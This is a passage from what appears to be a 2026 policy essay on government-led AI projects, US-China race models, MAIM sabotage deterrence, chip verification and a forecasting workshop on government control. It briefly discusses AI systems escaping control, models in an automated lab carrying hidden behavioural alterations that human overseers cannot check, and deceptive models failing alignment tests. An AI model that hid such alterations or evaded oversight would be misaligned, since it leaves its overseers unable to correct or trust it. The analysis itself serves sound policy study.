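The two systems differ most when a company objects. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, ten days after its co-founder Jack Ma had criticised them in a speech. Ant then restructured its business as the regulators wanted. Anthropic's case also began with officials angry at public criticism, but the company sued, and a judge blocked most of the sanctions in under three weeks. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling shows that the courts' protection has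 limits when the government invokes national security.

### Would a single project be faster?

Pooled computing power is the clearest advantage of a government-led project. If three developers with equal compute merged, the joint project would have three times as much as any of them had alone. If the compute used at the frontier grows three- to fivefold a year, that tripling equals eight to twelve months of growth.

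The project would get that gain only once, but bureaucracy would delay it every year. If approvals and secrecy slow research by a quarter, the project loses three months a year and the gain is gone after roughly three to four years. If they slow it by half, the gain is gone within two years. The merger would also take time, because staff would need clearances and perhaps new workplaces. A government project therefore looks fastest to people who expect the decisive advances within about three years, provided it can start quickly.

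A government-run AI project would be harder to fund than the Manhattan Project was. That project cost around $30 billion in today's money, about a tenth of what private investors put into US AI in 2025. If an AI project stopped selling to the public, it would lose much of the income that pays for its chips, and Congress would have to replace that income every year.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute has long defended "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can show serious harm. On that view, competing companies try different approaches and find ideas that a single planner would miss. Michael's remark that the leading model changes every month, maybe every week, is a good argument for competition. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic within months because other companies had built models of similar quality. If one national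 project had absorbed all these companies, the Pentagon would have had no other supplier.

Government offices can also be slow to use good models. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took twenty minutes with Claude at home, because GenAI.mil did not allow agents or a connection to email. This is one anonymous person's estimate, about office work rather than research, but a secure laboratory would have similar reasons to restrict its tools.

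A government-run project might also lose researchers. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against its work on Maven, and Google let the contract expire. In Anthropic's case, 38 people working at major AI companies told the court that the sanctions would discourage professional debate about AI's risks. Some of them would presumably refuse to join a military project, and security rules would exclude many foreign researchers who were willing to join.

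### Safety, and who could refuse

Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a government project and argued that it would be desirable. He wrote that nobody should want a company's chief executive to command a technology as powerful as superintelligence. He preferred the constitutional chain of command, with checks that have developed over centuries. He expected the leading companies to join more or less voluntarily, through arrangements like those between the Pentagon and aircraft makers such as Boeing. He argued that a secure lead would then give the project time to solve safety problems before a rival caught up.

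Having fewer companies in the race would remove one reason to cut corners. A developer that holds a model back for more testing today can lose customers to a competitor, which couldn't happen inside a single American project. But the project's leaders might not use the extra time. The 2024 commission wanted a race, and officials who had secured money for one might find it hard to justify a pause. A national project could also provoke foreign rivals to go faster.

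Merging developers would remove some of the checks they provide on one another. Anthropic searched its own test runs for break-ins after OpenAI disclosed one. In a single classified project, no second developer would have had reason to look, and the public would probably not have heard about either company's incidents.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have argued for a public option in AI, in which public institutions build models openly and answer to voters for them. These models would compete with private ones, so that citizens wouldn't depend entirely on a few companies. Apertus, an open model with published training data, is a small example. Two Swiss public universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released it in 2025. It is far behind the frontier, but it shows that a state can build AI without taking control of anyone else's.

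Aschenbrenner's argument about the chain of command looks weaker after the Anthropic dispute. Anthropic could refuse to support the mass surveillance of Americans because it owned the model. In a government laboratory, the same objection would come from an employee, whom a superior could overrule or dismiss. Hegseth would say this is right, since nobody elected Amodei. That is a fair point about ordinary military decisions, but it is less convincing for surveillance of voters, which might help a government stay in power. Congress and the courts could still object, but only if they knew about the programme.

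### Rules for a project nobody can leave

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralized project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether one is desirable. Her central proposal is a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress. The project would need the board's approval to train a new model or to give an existing one wider permissions. At fixed checkpoints, staff would have to present a positive case that the next step is safe, and both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. One team would manage risks and a separate team would estimate them, so that nobody assessed their own work. Planners would also prepare for events such as the theft of the model's weights or an attempt by insiders to seize power.

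She wants technical teams to report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever a model shows a capability from an agreed list, and whenever "effective compute" grows by a set multiple. Effective compute combines raw processing power with improvements in method. In 2025 OpenAI's safety framework required new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the companies would have to run tests about every four, seven and nine months, respectively.

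Calendar deadlines would fail first as research speeds up. At AIR-10, three months between reports would cover two and a half years of research at today's speed. Reports triggered by capabilities or compute would keep pace automatically, but the board would have to read and judge them ten times as often. A more serious weakness is that the board may not be independent. If a president who wanted speed could dismiss its members, the board would have little real power to say no.

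### A laboratory without its staff

Researchers currently have some power over both companies and governments because they can resign. The Defense Production Act can't make them stay, and model weights soon become outdated without the people who understand them. A government that seized a developer in 2026 against its employees' wishes would get a strong model but might struggle to build the next one.

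Automated research would weaken that protection. On FrontierML, the model-training test, Claude Opus 5.5 already comes close to a human researcher. If AI systems could do most of the work, a government would mainly need the weights, the training software and data, and enough chips. It could take over a laboratory and continue the research even if most of the staff left. It would also no longer have to admit foreign researchers or keep employees who object, which would make two of the main practical arguments against a government project much weaker.

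But FrontierML tasks are small and have clear scores, while running a frontier laboratory also involves choosing which problems matter, noticing that an experiment measured the wrong thing, and repairing hardware. A few hundred cooperative specialists might be enough for that, far fewer than the leading developers employ. The hardest job to hand over to AI would be checking whether the AI systems doing the research were doing what the government wanted. Without the people best able to inspect a model, officials would have to rely on other models, which might share its faults. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon feared that a supplier could secretly alter a model's behaviour. Models from a laboratory run by AI could contain such alterations without any human having made them.

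Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants the board to set firm limits on what AI systems may decide in research, and to increase human oversight as those systems speed the research up. She also wants an advance plan for using automated labour for safety as well as capabilities. Both measures require people who can understand the work and are willing to stop it, so a government that expected to automate its laboratory would still have reason to keep experienced researchers, including those who disagree with it.

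## How rival states react

When a government restricts its AI developers, guards their secrets or takes them over, it also changes what other governments fear and what they can do. One state's measure can therefore slow down or speed up AI development in every country. If chip controls hold China back, US developers face less pressure and can test a model for longer before release. But if the same controls convince China's government that the US wants to keep China weak permanently, China may spend more on AI and both countries may hurry. The theft of a model also adds to the hurry, because the victim loses the lead that let it be careful.

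### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned this reasoning into a simple mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety effort, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so only the winner's precautions matter.

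The teams also feel some "enmity", *e*, towards each other. A team gets a value of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.0 and the follower 0.8, both know this, and enmity is 1. If the leader took full precautions, its score would be 0, and the follower could win with any safety effort below 0.8. It would do so because it gains nothing by losing. The leader therefore cuts its own effort, and the follower cuts further, until the leader's effort falls to 0.2. The leader's score is then 0.8, and the follower could match it only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain. The leader therefore wins, with an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

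With lower enmity, the follower gives up sooner. If the capability gap is Δ, the follower can win only with an effort just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's effort. Winning is then worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity. The leader's effort settles where these are equal, at *s* = Δ/*e*, or at 1 if the gap is larger than the enmity. The table shows how the example changes when a security measure or a theft changes either team's capability, with enmity still at 1.

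| Event | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader's safety effort | Winning score | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 80% |
| Chip controls hold the follower back | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 60% |
| The follower steals a model | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 95% |
| A domestic rule slows the leader | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 90% |
| An agreement slows both | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 80% |

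The model has no calendar, but if a higher score means an earlier finish, the follower sets the pace. The winning score in the table always equals the follower's capability. Chip controls therefore slow both teams, and theft speeds both up. A rule that burdens only the leader doesn't slow the race at all, because the leader makes up the lost ground by cutting precautions. An agreement that slows both teams equally delays the finish but doesn't make it safer, unless it also covers precautions or the teams use the extra time to learn how to make AI safe. (The model leaves that kind of learning out.)

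Controls can also make the two sides more hostile, which can cancel the safety benefit of a wider gap. Suppose enmity starts at 0.5 and the gap at 0.2, which gives a safety effort of 0.4 and a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If controls widen the gap to 0.4 and enmity stays the same, the risk falls to 20 per cent. If they also raise enmity to 1, the risk stays at 60 per cent.

The percentages are not forecasts, because Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with one winner, in which every team feels the same enmity and each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit. The last assumption looks the most doubtful to me. A model that deceives its users is a worse product, so some safety work also helps a company compete. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor alignment tests even though its competitors were close behind. Real AI races also have many rounds, and a team that is behind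 has less reason to gamble everything on one round if it expects another.

### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also asked how the danger depends on what the teams know and how many of them compete. They assumed that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some upper limit. A high limit means that skill matters more than risk-taking. With a limit of 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

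| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that can see a rival just behind it cuts its precautions, while a team that knows nothing about anyone's capability has no particular reason to. But when enmity is low and risk-taking matters a lot, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that didn't need to take risks.

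On this reasoning, the British and American tests that measured how far Kimi K3 trailed US models could themselves be slightly dangerous, and such tests could be more dangerous when the gap is small. But states need information about each other before they can trust an agreement. The basic model leaves this out because its teams can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

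The recommendation to encourage teams to merge doesn't clearly support a single national AI project. Merging the American developers would still leave Chinese rivals, and a project run by the US government would probably alarm Beijing more than several competing companies do.

### Racing, and whether it defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing to build superintelligence is extremely dangerous if the two premises behind the case for racing are true. The first premise is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states understand this and put their own survival first. The paper doesn't argue that either premise is true.

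A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could keep up with gradual improvement. It also has to undermine nuclear deterrence, which lets a weaker state protect itself by threatening nuclear retaliation. A nuclear-armed rival would therefore see a superintelligence project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished, hoping to keep the war limited.

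Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. The rival might not realise how important superintelligence is, which contradicts the second premise. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given the scale it would need. Or the rival might believe it can win the race, but then the race is close and the United States can't count on winning.

Winning the race would bring further dangers. An AI system able to overpower a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. The rapid growth that makes the advantage decisive also leaves the least time to work out how to control the system. Even if the state kept control, the system would give its operators so much power at home that elections and courts might no longer restrain them. If a state had, for example, an 80 per cent chance of getting past each of the three dangers (war,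 loss of control and the end of its democracy), it would have only about a 50 per cent chance of getting past them all.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose a state values restraint by both sides at 3, racing alone at 2, a race between both at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. It should hold back if it thinks the other side is more likely than not to do the same. But if racing alone were worth 4, it should race whatever it expects the other side to do. Their argument therefore depends on whether a lone winner would be worse off than two states that had both held back.

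Others have reached similar conclusions by modelling the race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that conditions for cooperation could arise when a game-theoretic model of rival states includes shared risks, such as misuse and misaligned AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

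*The Manhattan Trap* argues convincingly against a race for total military dominance. Its case against ordinary competition is much weaker, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Most US policy so far fits that description, but a rival may not be able to distinguish it from a race to superintelligence.

I'm also less sure than they are that a rival would attack. American officials discussed striking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it, even though China couldn't have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders considering an attack on US data centres would face a much more dangerous opponent. War could start less directly, though. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis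 over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

Even if states face a trust dilemma, they may still race. In the example above, a state that gives its rival a 40 per cent chance of holding back should race, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Many people who favour racing believe that China won't hold back. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) responds to an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how China would react to an overwhelming American lead, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to provide one.

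RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an account of crisis exercises about the arrival of AGI, suggests that officials might disagree in a similar way. Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up US development or obstruct China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the US advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Both groups faced the same scenario, so the arrival of AGI wouldn't by itself resolve the disagreement.

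### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A state that can't win the race and doesn't trust its rival to stop might try to sabotage the rival's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the cold war condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, which should deter states from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI superpowers are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

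They describe an escalation ladder:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt a training run, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or the power stations that supply it.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

If the threat works, it slows frontier development everywhere, since nobody wants to be the first to cross the line. If it doesn't, states will probably spend money on hiding, guarding and duplicating their data centres, which would slow development less and make it harder to monitor.

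The most basic doubt is whether a state would notice a rival's progress in time. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay from February 2026, doubts that intelligence about that progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that big data centres are hard to hide and that companies with thousands of employees leak information. The evidence is mixed. Even the US government learned of Mythos about a month late, but Chinese spies may already be inside the leading US developers.

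Time would matter even more once AI sped up research. If a spy agency took six weeks to confirm that a rival had reached AIR-10, the rival would have made more than a year's progress at today's speed in that time.

Deterrence also needs a red line that all sides can recognize. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that red lines have to be clearly communicated, possible to monitor and related to the activity the deterring state wants to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems improve AI with little human help. The fear is reasonable, but an intelligence recursion makes a poor red line because companies approach it gradually. Claude Opus 5.5 is already close to a human researcher on FrontierML, and a government would struggle to say which further improvement justified an attack.

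Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to plans to stop a whole industry, but a weaker one to plans to spoil one important training run. Because the United States has far more computing power, spread over more owners, it would be harder for China to disable the American effort than for the United States to disable the Chinese one.

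The risk of escalation seems to me the most serious objection to MAIM. Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each government watches the other's laboratories with near-paranoia and might start a war over something it has misread. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree on the escalation ladder in advance, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. These steps would help, but governments that could agree on them might also be able to agree to limit AI directly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM also requires leaders on both sides to believe that pressing ahead carries a substantial risk of sabotage or war. A government that doubted its rival would act would carry on, and the rival would then have to attack or back down.

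Even successful deterrence probably wouldn't last. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that better chips and methods will erode it, presumably because smaller and less visible projects could eventually do the same work. The delay would still be valuable because it would give researchers more time to solve safety problems. But the paper acknowledges that deterrence, like an open race, raises the risk of escalation.

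MAIM also conflicts with protecting model weights. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that security would have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and interfere with it. The SL5 security level is meant to stop those same states. A US programme to reach SL5 might make theft less likely but also persuade Beijing that it was about to lose its chance to intervene.

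Mazarr proposes an alternative he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". Washington and Beijing would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also gather better intelligence, keep up in AI, and protect its infrastructure and society so that no sudden attack could succeed. He argues that the United States and the Soviet Union avoided open war during the cold war because neither could disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM makes first strikes part of the system.

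His proposal depends on AI advancing in many uneven steps rather than one leap. He predicted that dangerous incidents, including some loss of control, might begin within months, and the summer's break-ins fit that prediction well. They don't rule out a later leap. If AI research speeds up as much as many developers expect, the gradual progress he assumes could become rapid.

### Agreeing to hold back

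Governments can resolve the trust dilemma if they can check what each other is doing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a system for this modelled on nuclear oversight. Governments would first regulate large training runs at home. An international agency would then monitor those national systems, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear sites. Countries outside the system wouldn't be allowed to import the best chips, which would give them a reason to join.

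The chip supply chain makes this plausible. Belfield notes that many steps involve only one to three companies, whereas each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between six and 59 manufacturers. He proposes giving every advanced chip a unique identity in a registry, recording each change of owner and auditing chips at random. Auditors could also send a puzzle to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that didn't answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run, though the test wouldn't reveal what it was computing.

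Large training runs are hard to hide from this method, but smuggled chips and more efficient training would weaken it. Several governments have used 10²⁶ calculations as the threshold for giving a training run special attention. To reach it in 90 days, a developer needs about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips working at 40 per cent of their top speed. ChinaTalk's middle estimate for smuggled chips in China equals about 450,000 H100s, enough for 14 such runs at once, and none of those chips would start out in an honest registry. More efficient training would also lower the number of chips that inspectors have to find. If the computing power needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, about 4,000 chips would be enough two years later.

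Belfield acknowledges that his scheme would make much less sense if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, reduced the need for huge data centres. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic, because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. Inspections have worked in the past under those conditions. But their expectation fits poorly with the industry of 2026, in which companies train their most advanced models for sale and often use the same kinds of chips to serve customers, so a limit on superintelligence would also have to cover their ordinary business.

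Hendrycks and colleagues raise a political objection to a moratorium that starts when a model shows a dangerous ability. Armed forces want many of those abilities, including hacking, so they would be reluctant to stop then. Without verification, each side would continue for fear that the other was working in secret. But the same distrust would undermine MAIM, so this seems a better argument for investing in verification than for giving up on restraint.

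Many employees of frontier AI companies want governments to make that investment. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warns that AI research may soon be largely automated and that nobody has the tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The statement had 1,134 signatures by 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,171 by the next day. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

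The employees who signed the statement want the option to slow down, because every company and country is under pressure not to do so alone. They aren't asking anyone to slow down yet, so ABC7's headline, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), slightly overstates their position. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that signing helped to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Such knowledge is useful in itself in a trust dilemma, because each side's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. But the first twenty signatories listed all work for American companies or organisations linked to them, so the statement gives a Chinese developer or official little evidence about how China would behave.

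Work on the practical details is still at an early stage. In *Import AI 473*, Clark describes a research agenda on how to pace AI, written by academics at Harvard, Cambridge, Toronto and elsewhere. They distinguish things that only one developer can use at a time, such as chips and researchers' hours, from things that anyone can copy, such as weights and algorithms. Governments can monitor or tax chips, but they have little hope of controlling an algorithm once it has spread. The academics also ask who would decide to start a slowdown, how others would check compliance, and how the slowdown would end.

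The hardest part of a pause could be ending it. Computing gets cheaper during a pause, so developers could make a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. A slowdown could also concentrate power among those still allowed to do the research. Starting early gives people more time to prepare, while starting late lets them use better AI to design a more precise intervention. In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean and colleagues set out a much more ambitious plan, in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040 under "mutually assured compute destruction".

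Diplomacy has made little progress in limiting AI development. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promise was sensible but easy to make, because neither government wanted to hand those decisions to a machine. It didn't limit the models either country could build.

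The two governments have since argued for different kinds of international order. China proposed a global AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, while President Trump opposes any international authority over the technology. A commentary from Fudan University describes global AI governance as at an impasse. Supporting an international body commits China to little as long as Washington refuses to join one, so that support is weak evidence of which limits Beijing would accept. If talks did produce an agreement, companies would also have to comply with it. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that private developers hold most of the ability to develop new models and most of the insight into their strengths and weaknesses.

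### RAND's advice to keep options open

Nobody knows which of these reactions would be best, so RAND's 2026 paper on "Freedom of Action", as Clark summarises it, recommends that the United States spend money now to keep several strategies possible. The money would pay for AI safety research, tools for assessing what AI systems at home and abroad can do, and technology for verifying a future agreement. The United States would also adapt its security agencies to AI and prepare emergency plans.

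RAND describes seven possible strategies for the United States, and the choice among them depends on five uncertainties. The United States could dominate AI, develop it jointly with China, or prepare for it through informal coordination. It could seek a verified global halt, or stop its own frontier work and suppress everyone else's, by force if necessary. It could also rely on markets to make AI safe. If everything else fails, it could build protected settlements so that some people survive.

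| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI close to being too dangerous? | Buy time and build defences | Faster development looks better |
| Can humans and advanced AI coexist stably? | Build and deploy it | Restrain or suppress it |
| Can states agree to hold back? | Cooperation becomes possible | Only coercion can restrain AI |
| Can one state gain a decisive lead? | Going it alone may be sensible | Nobody can dictate terms |
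| Can controls suppress a rival's programme? | Forceful deterrence becomes possible | Others can press ahead unpunished |

These questions help organise the disagreement. *The Manhattan Trap*, for example, assumes that the answer to the fourth question is yes and argues that the answer to the third is also yes, while Mazarr expects the answer to the fourth to be no.

Other RAND work gives similar advice. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) recommends building both the conditions for human–AI coexistence and a global security system stable enough to allow it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States focus on avoiding disaster however fast the race moves, rather than on winning or slowing it.

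Keeping options open is difficult because some options interfere with others and some may expire. A secret crash programme to dominate AI would make Beijing less likely to trust an offer of restraint. A chip registry is easier to start before millions more chips have changed hands, and a government that waits to learn whether AI is close to being too dangerous may get its answer too late. RAND's advice is therefore most useful for measures that would help under almost any strategy, such as verification tools and stronger cyber defences, and less useful for deciding when to stop waiting and choose a strategy.

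Clark thinks current US policy mostly resembles the strategy of relying on markets, and he compares it to spending everything on a faster engine and nothing on brakes. He signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so he isn't neutral. "Nothing" is also too strong, because the government does test frontier models. But the June order that expanded this testing came without a new budget, which supports his main complaint.

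### How Washington and Beijing have behaved

So far, the US and Chinese governments have behaved more like commercial and military competitors than like states that expect superintelligence to decide everything. Mazarr reports that US officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. According to most accounts he has seen, Chinese experts don't expect a sudden moment of strategic defeat. They consider the spread and use of AI as important as having the best model.

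The United States and China do not appear to be treating superintelligence as a decisive weapon. President Trump has talked of winning superintelligence, but his administration has licensed large sales of AI chips to Chinese companies. A government that believed the first superintelligence would decide the military balance would probably not help its main rival build one. Beijing is paying for its own chip industry, but it still lets its leading developers publish the weights of models that American companies can download.

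Another possible explanation is that governments are inconsistent. Nvidia wants to sell chips, officials want a trade deal, and nobody makes the whole policy fit the president's speeches. That would make their conduct weaker evidence of what leaders believe, but it also counts against the idea that two rational states are calculating whether to race. A state that drifts into a race through habit and lobbying might not notice when it has frightened its rival.

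The two countries are competing, but neither has gathered its developers into a single crash programme. Spying and distillation are common, which is some evidence that states will take the lowest step on the sabotage ladder but no evidence that they will go higher. The Trump administration reportedly asked companies to pause one line of research, so Washington may be willing to restrain work that poses a particular danger even while it rejects a general slowdown. Narrow agreements, such as one to keep AI from helping terrorists make biological weapons, therefore look more achievable than a limit on capabilities.

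These habits could change quickly if either government became convinced that automated research was about to produce a decisive lead. The first signs would probably be changes in chip licensing and open-weight releases. If Washington stopped all advanced chip sales to China during a trade truce, or Beijing told its developers to keep their best models secret, the other side would have good reason to think its rival's beliefs had changed.

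## How likely forecasters think government control is

A rival country's fears depend partly on whether it expects the US government to build superintelligence itself. Confident claims either way can do harm, because a country that thinks an American project is imminent may start its own. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (2025), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Anderson-Samways and Delaney give this as a reason to estimate the odds of such a project carefully. Earlier predictions came mostly from individual authors' intuitions, but Anderson-Samways and Delaney questioned a group of professional forecasters and people with experience of the US government.

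### How the 2025 workshop worked

The organisers listed 82 candidates, invited 26 and ended up with 11 participants: six forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The experts' past employers included the Defense Department, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies.

The three-hour online session followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a method for getting numerical estimates from experts when good data don't exist. After some training in forecasting, participants made estimates alone. They then read one another's pseudonymous estimates and reasons, saw data on who had developed past technologies, discussed their disagreements and gave final answers. The organisers averaged those answers and didn't push for agreement, since a forced consensus would have given a false sense of certainty.

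Participants estimated the chance that a government-led project would build AIR-10, the hypothetical system that makes AI research ten times faster. They had to assume that AIR-10 would first appear in the United States by the end of 2035. In principle, a developer could test whether a system qualifies by giving some research teams ten weeks with no AI newer than 2022 and others one week with the new system. The system would qualify if judges who didn't know which team was which rated the work equally good.

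By this definition, a project is government-led only if the government can control when development starts and stops and also acquires the finished model. Anderson-Samways and Delaney describe two cases that fall short. In one, the White House gets daily reports on a company's training run and could halt it, but the company finishes the run and deploys the model itself. In the other, the government has no role in training, but a law makes the company hand over a copy of any militarily important model. A government with both powers could meet the definition, even if it never halted a training run. Two statutes might therefore be enough to make a project government-led, without anything resembling the Manhattan Project.

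### About one chance in three

The average estimate was 34 per cent. The forecasters averaged 28 per cent and the policy experts 40 per cent. Participants also gave a range that they were 90 per cent confident would contain the estimate an ideal forecaster would make with all the available information. On average, this range ran from 11 to 61 per cent.

The 34 per cent is a conditional forecast, so someone who thinks AIR-10 has a 60 per cent chance of arriving in the United States by 2035 should put the overall chance of a government-led AIR-10 by then at about 20 per cent.

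Participants divided the 34 per cent among five forms:

| Form of project | Chance | A reason for | A reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of several laboratories | 14% | The government needn't pick a winner | The companies are rivals |
| One private contractor | 9% | Companies already want to build AIR-10 and would welcome the money | The government would have to pick a winner |
| Government laboratory | 4% | The government could ban private research and hire the staff | Government laboratories are far behind in chips and talent |
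| Nationalization partway through | 4% | A disaster might call for fast action | The public and lobbyists would oppose it |
| Legal compulsion | 3% | It would be a quick response to an adversary's breakthrough | Companies are trying to build AIR-10 anyway |

The figure for nationalization covers only a takeover while a company is building AIR-10. If the government took the company over before the project began, the result would count as a government laboratory, and a takeover after AIR-10 was finished wouldn't count. Two participants thought a takeover after completion was more likely than one midway, because officials might not realise what a training run would produce.

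The main argument for a government-led project was national security, especially if China seemed close to catching up. Four participants replied that the government would rather support private developers than replace them, and four said that AIR-10 might arrive before the government had organised anything. Three expected officials to acquire such a system only once it existed. One participant doubted that officials would notice the milestone: "I expect labs to easily break it without any government attention."

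The argument about speed matters more now than it did in 2025, because AI does a growing share of AI research. Suppose the chance of a government-led project is 15 per cent if AIR-10 arrives by the end of 2028 and 45 per cent if it arrives later. If early and late arrival are equally likely, the overall chance is 30 per cent. If early arrival becomes 80 per cent likely, the overall chance falls to 21 per cent, even though the 15 and 45 per cent estimates haven't changed. But officials' greater involvement in 2026 makes a government-led project more likely, so it's hard to say whether the same group would now give a higher or lower estimate.

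Participants saw a 46 per cent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control the project if the government led it (53 per cent among the experts and 40 per cent among the forecasters). Military control is more likely because national security would be the main motive and the Defense Department has a large budget. It is less likely because the Energy Department has more high-performance computers and military control might exclude foreign researchers. The organisers calculated a figure of 77 per cent from the historical comparisons, but only after the workshop. Events since then fit both views, as the NSA decides which models fall under the June 2026 review and the Energy Department runs the Genesis Mission.

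### How the comparison class drives the answer

Forecasters often start from a base rate, how often something happened in similar cases. Anderson-Samways and Delaney collected 35 past American technologies in five classes and checked how many came from projects that met their definition.

| Comparison class | Share that was government-led |
|---|---|
| Megaprojects costing more than 0.1 per cent of US GDP | 78% |
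| Ambitious goals of an established science or engineering field | 63% |
| Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy | 40% |
| Historically significant AI models | 23% |

AIR-10 could belong to all five classes. The organisers therefore gave participants a tool that let them weight each class and estimated how each feature affects the chance of government leadership. With equal weights it produced 59 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 21 to 88. (A plain average of the five shares would be 52 per cent.)

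Much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give past AI models. The other four classes average about 60 per cent. In a plain weighted average, reaching the workshop's 34 per cent would require putting about 70 per cent of the weight on past AI models. That is defensible, since private companies built most of those models and are still ahead. But most of the models were cheap and had little military value, so the government had no strong reason to build them. It might have a strong reason to build a system that could decide a war.

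The case for treating AIR-10 as a megaproject depends on which spending one counts. A single training run costing a few billion dollars is well below 0.1% of US GDP, or roughly $30 billion, but the $286 billion that private investors put into US AI in 2025 is far above it. Private investors' willingness to fund AI is also a reason to doubt the comparison, because governments often lead megaprojects that nobody else will fund.

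The base rates are also fragile. In a class of seven technologies, relabelling one moves the share by 14 percentage points. The labels depend on which moment counts as the invention. For example, the Wright brothers built their aeroplane privately, but armed forces paid for much of the later development of aircraft. Anderson-Samways and Delaney also excluded international efforts such as the Human Genome Project, although the US government was its largest funder.

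### Why discussion barely moved anyone

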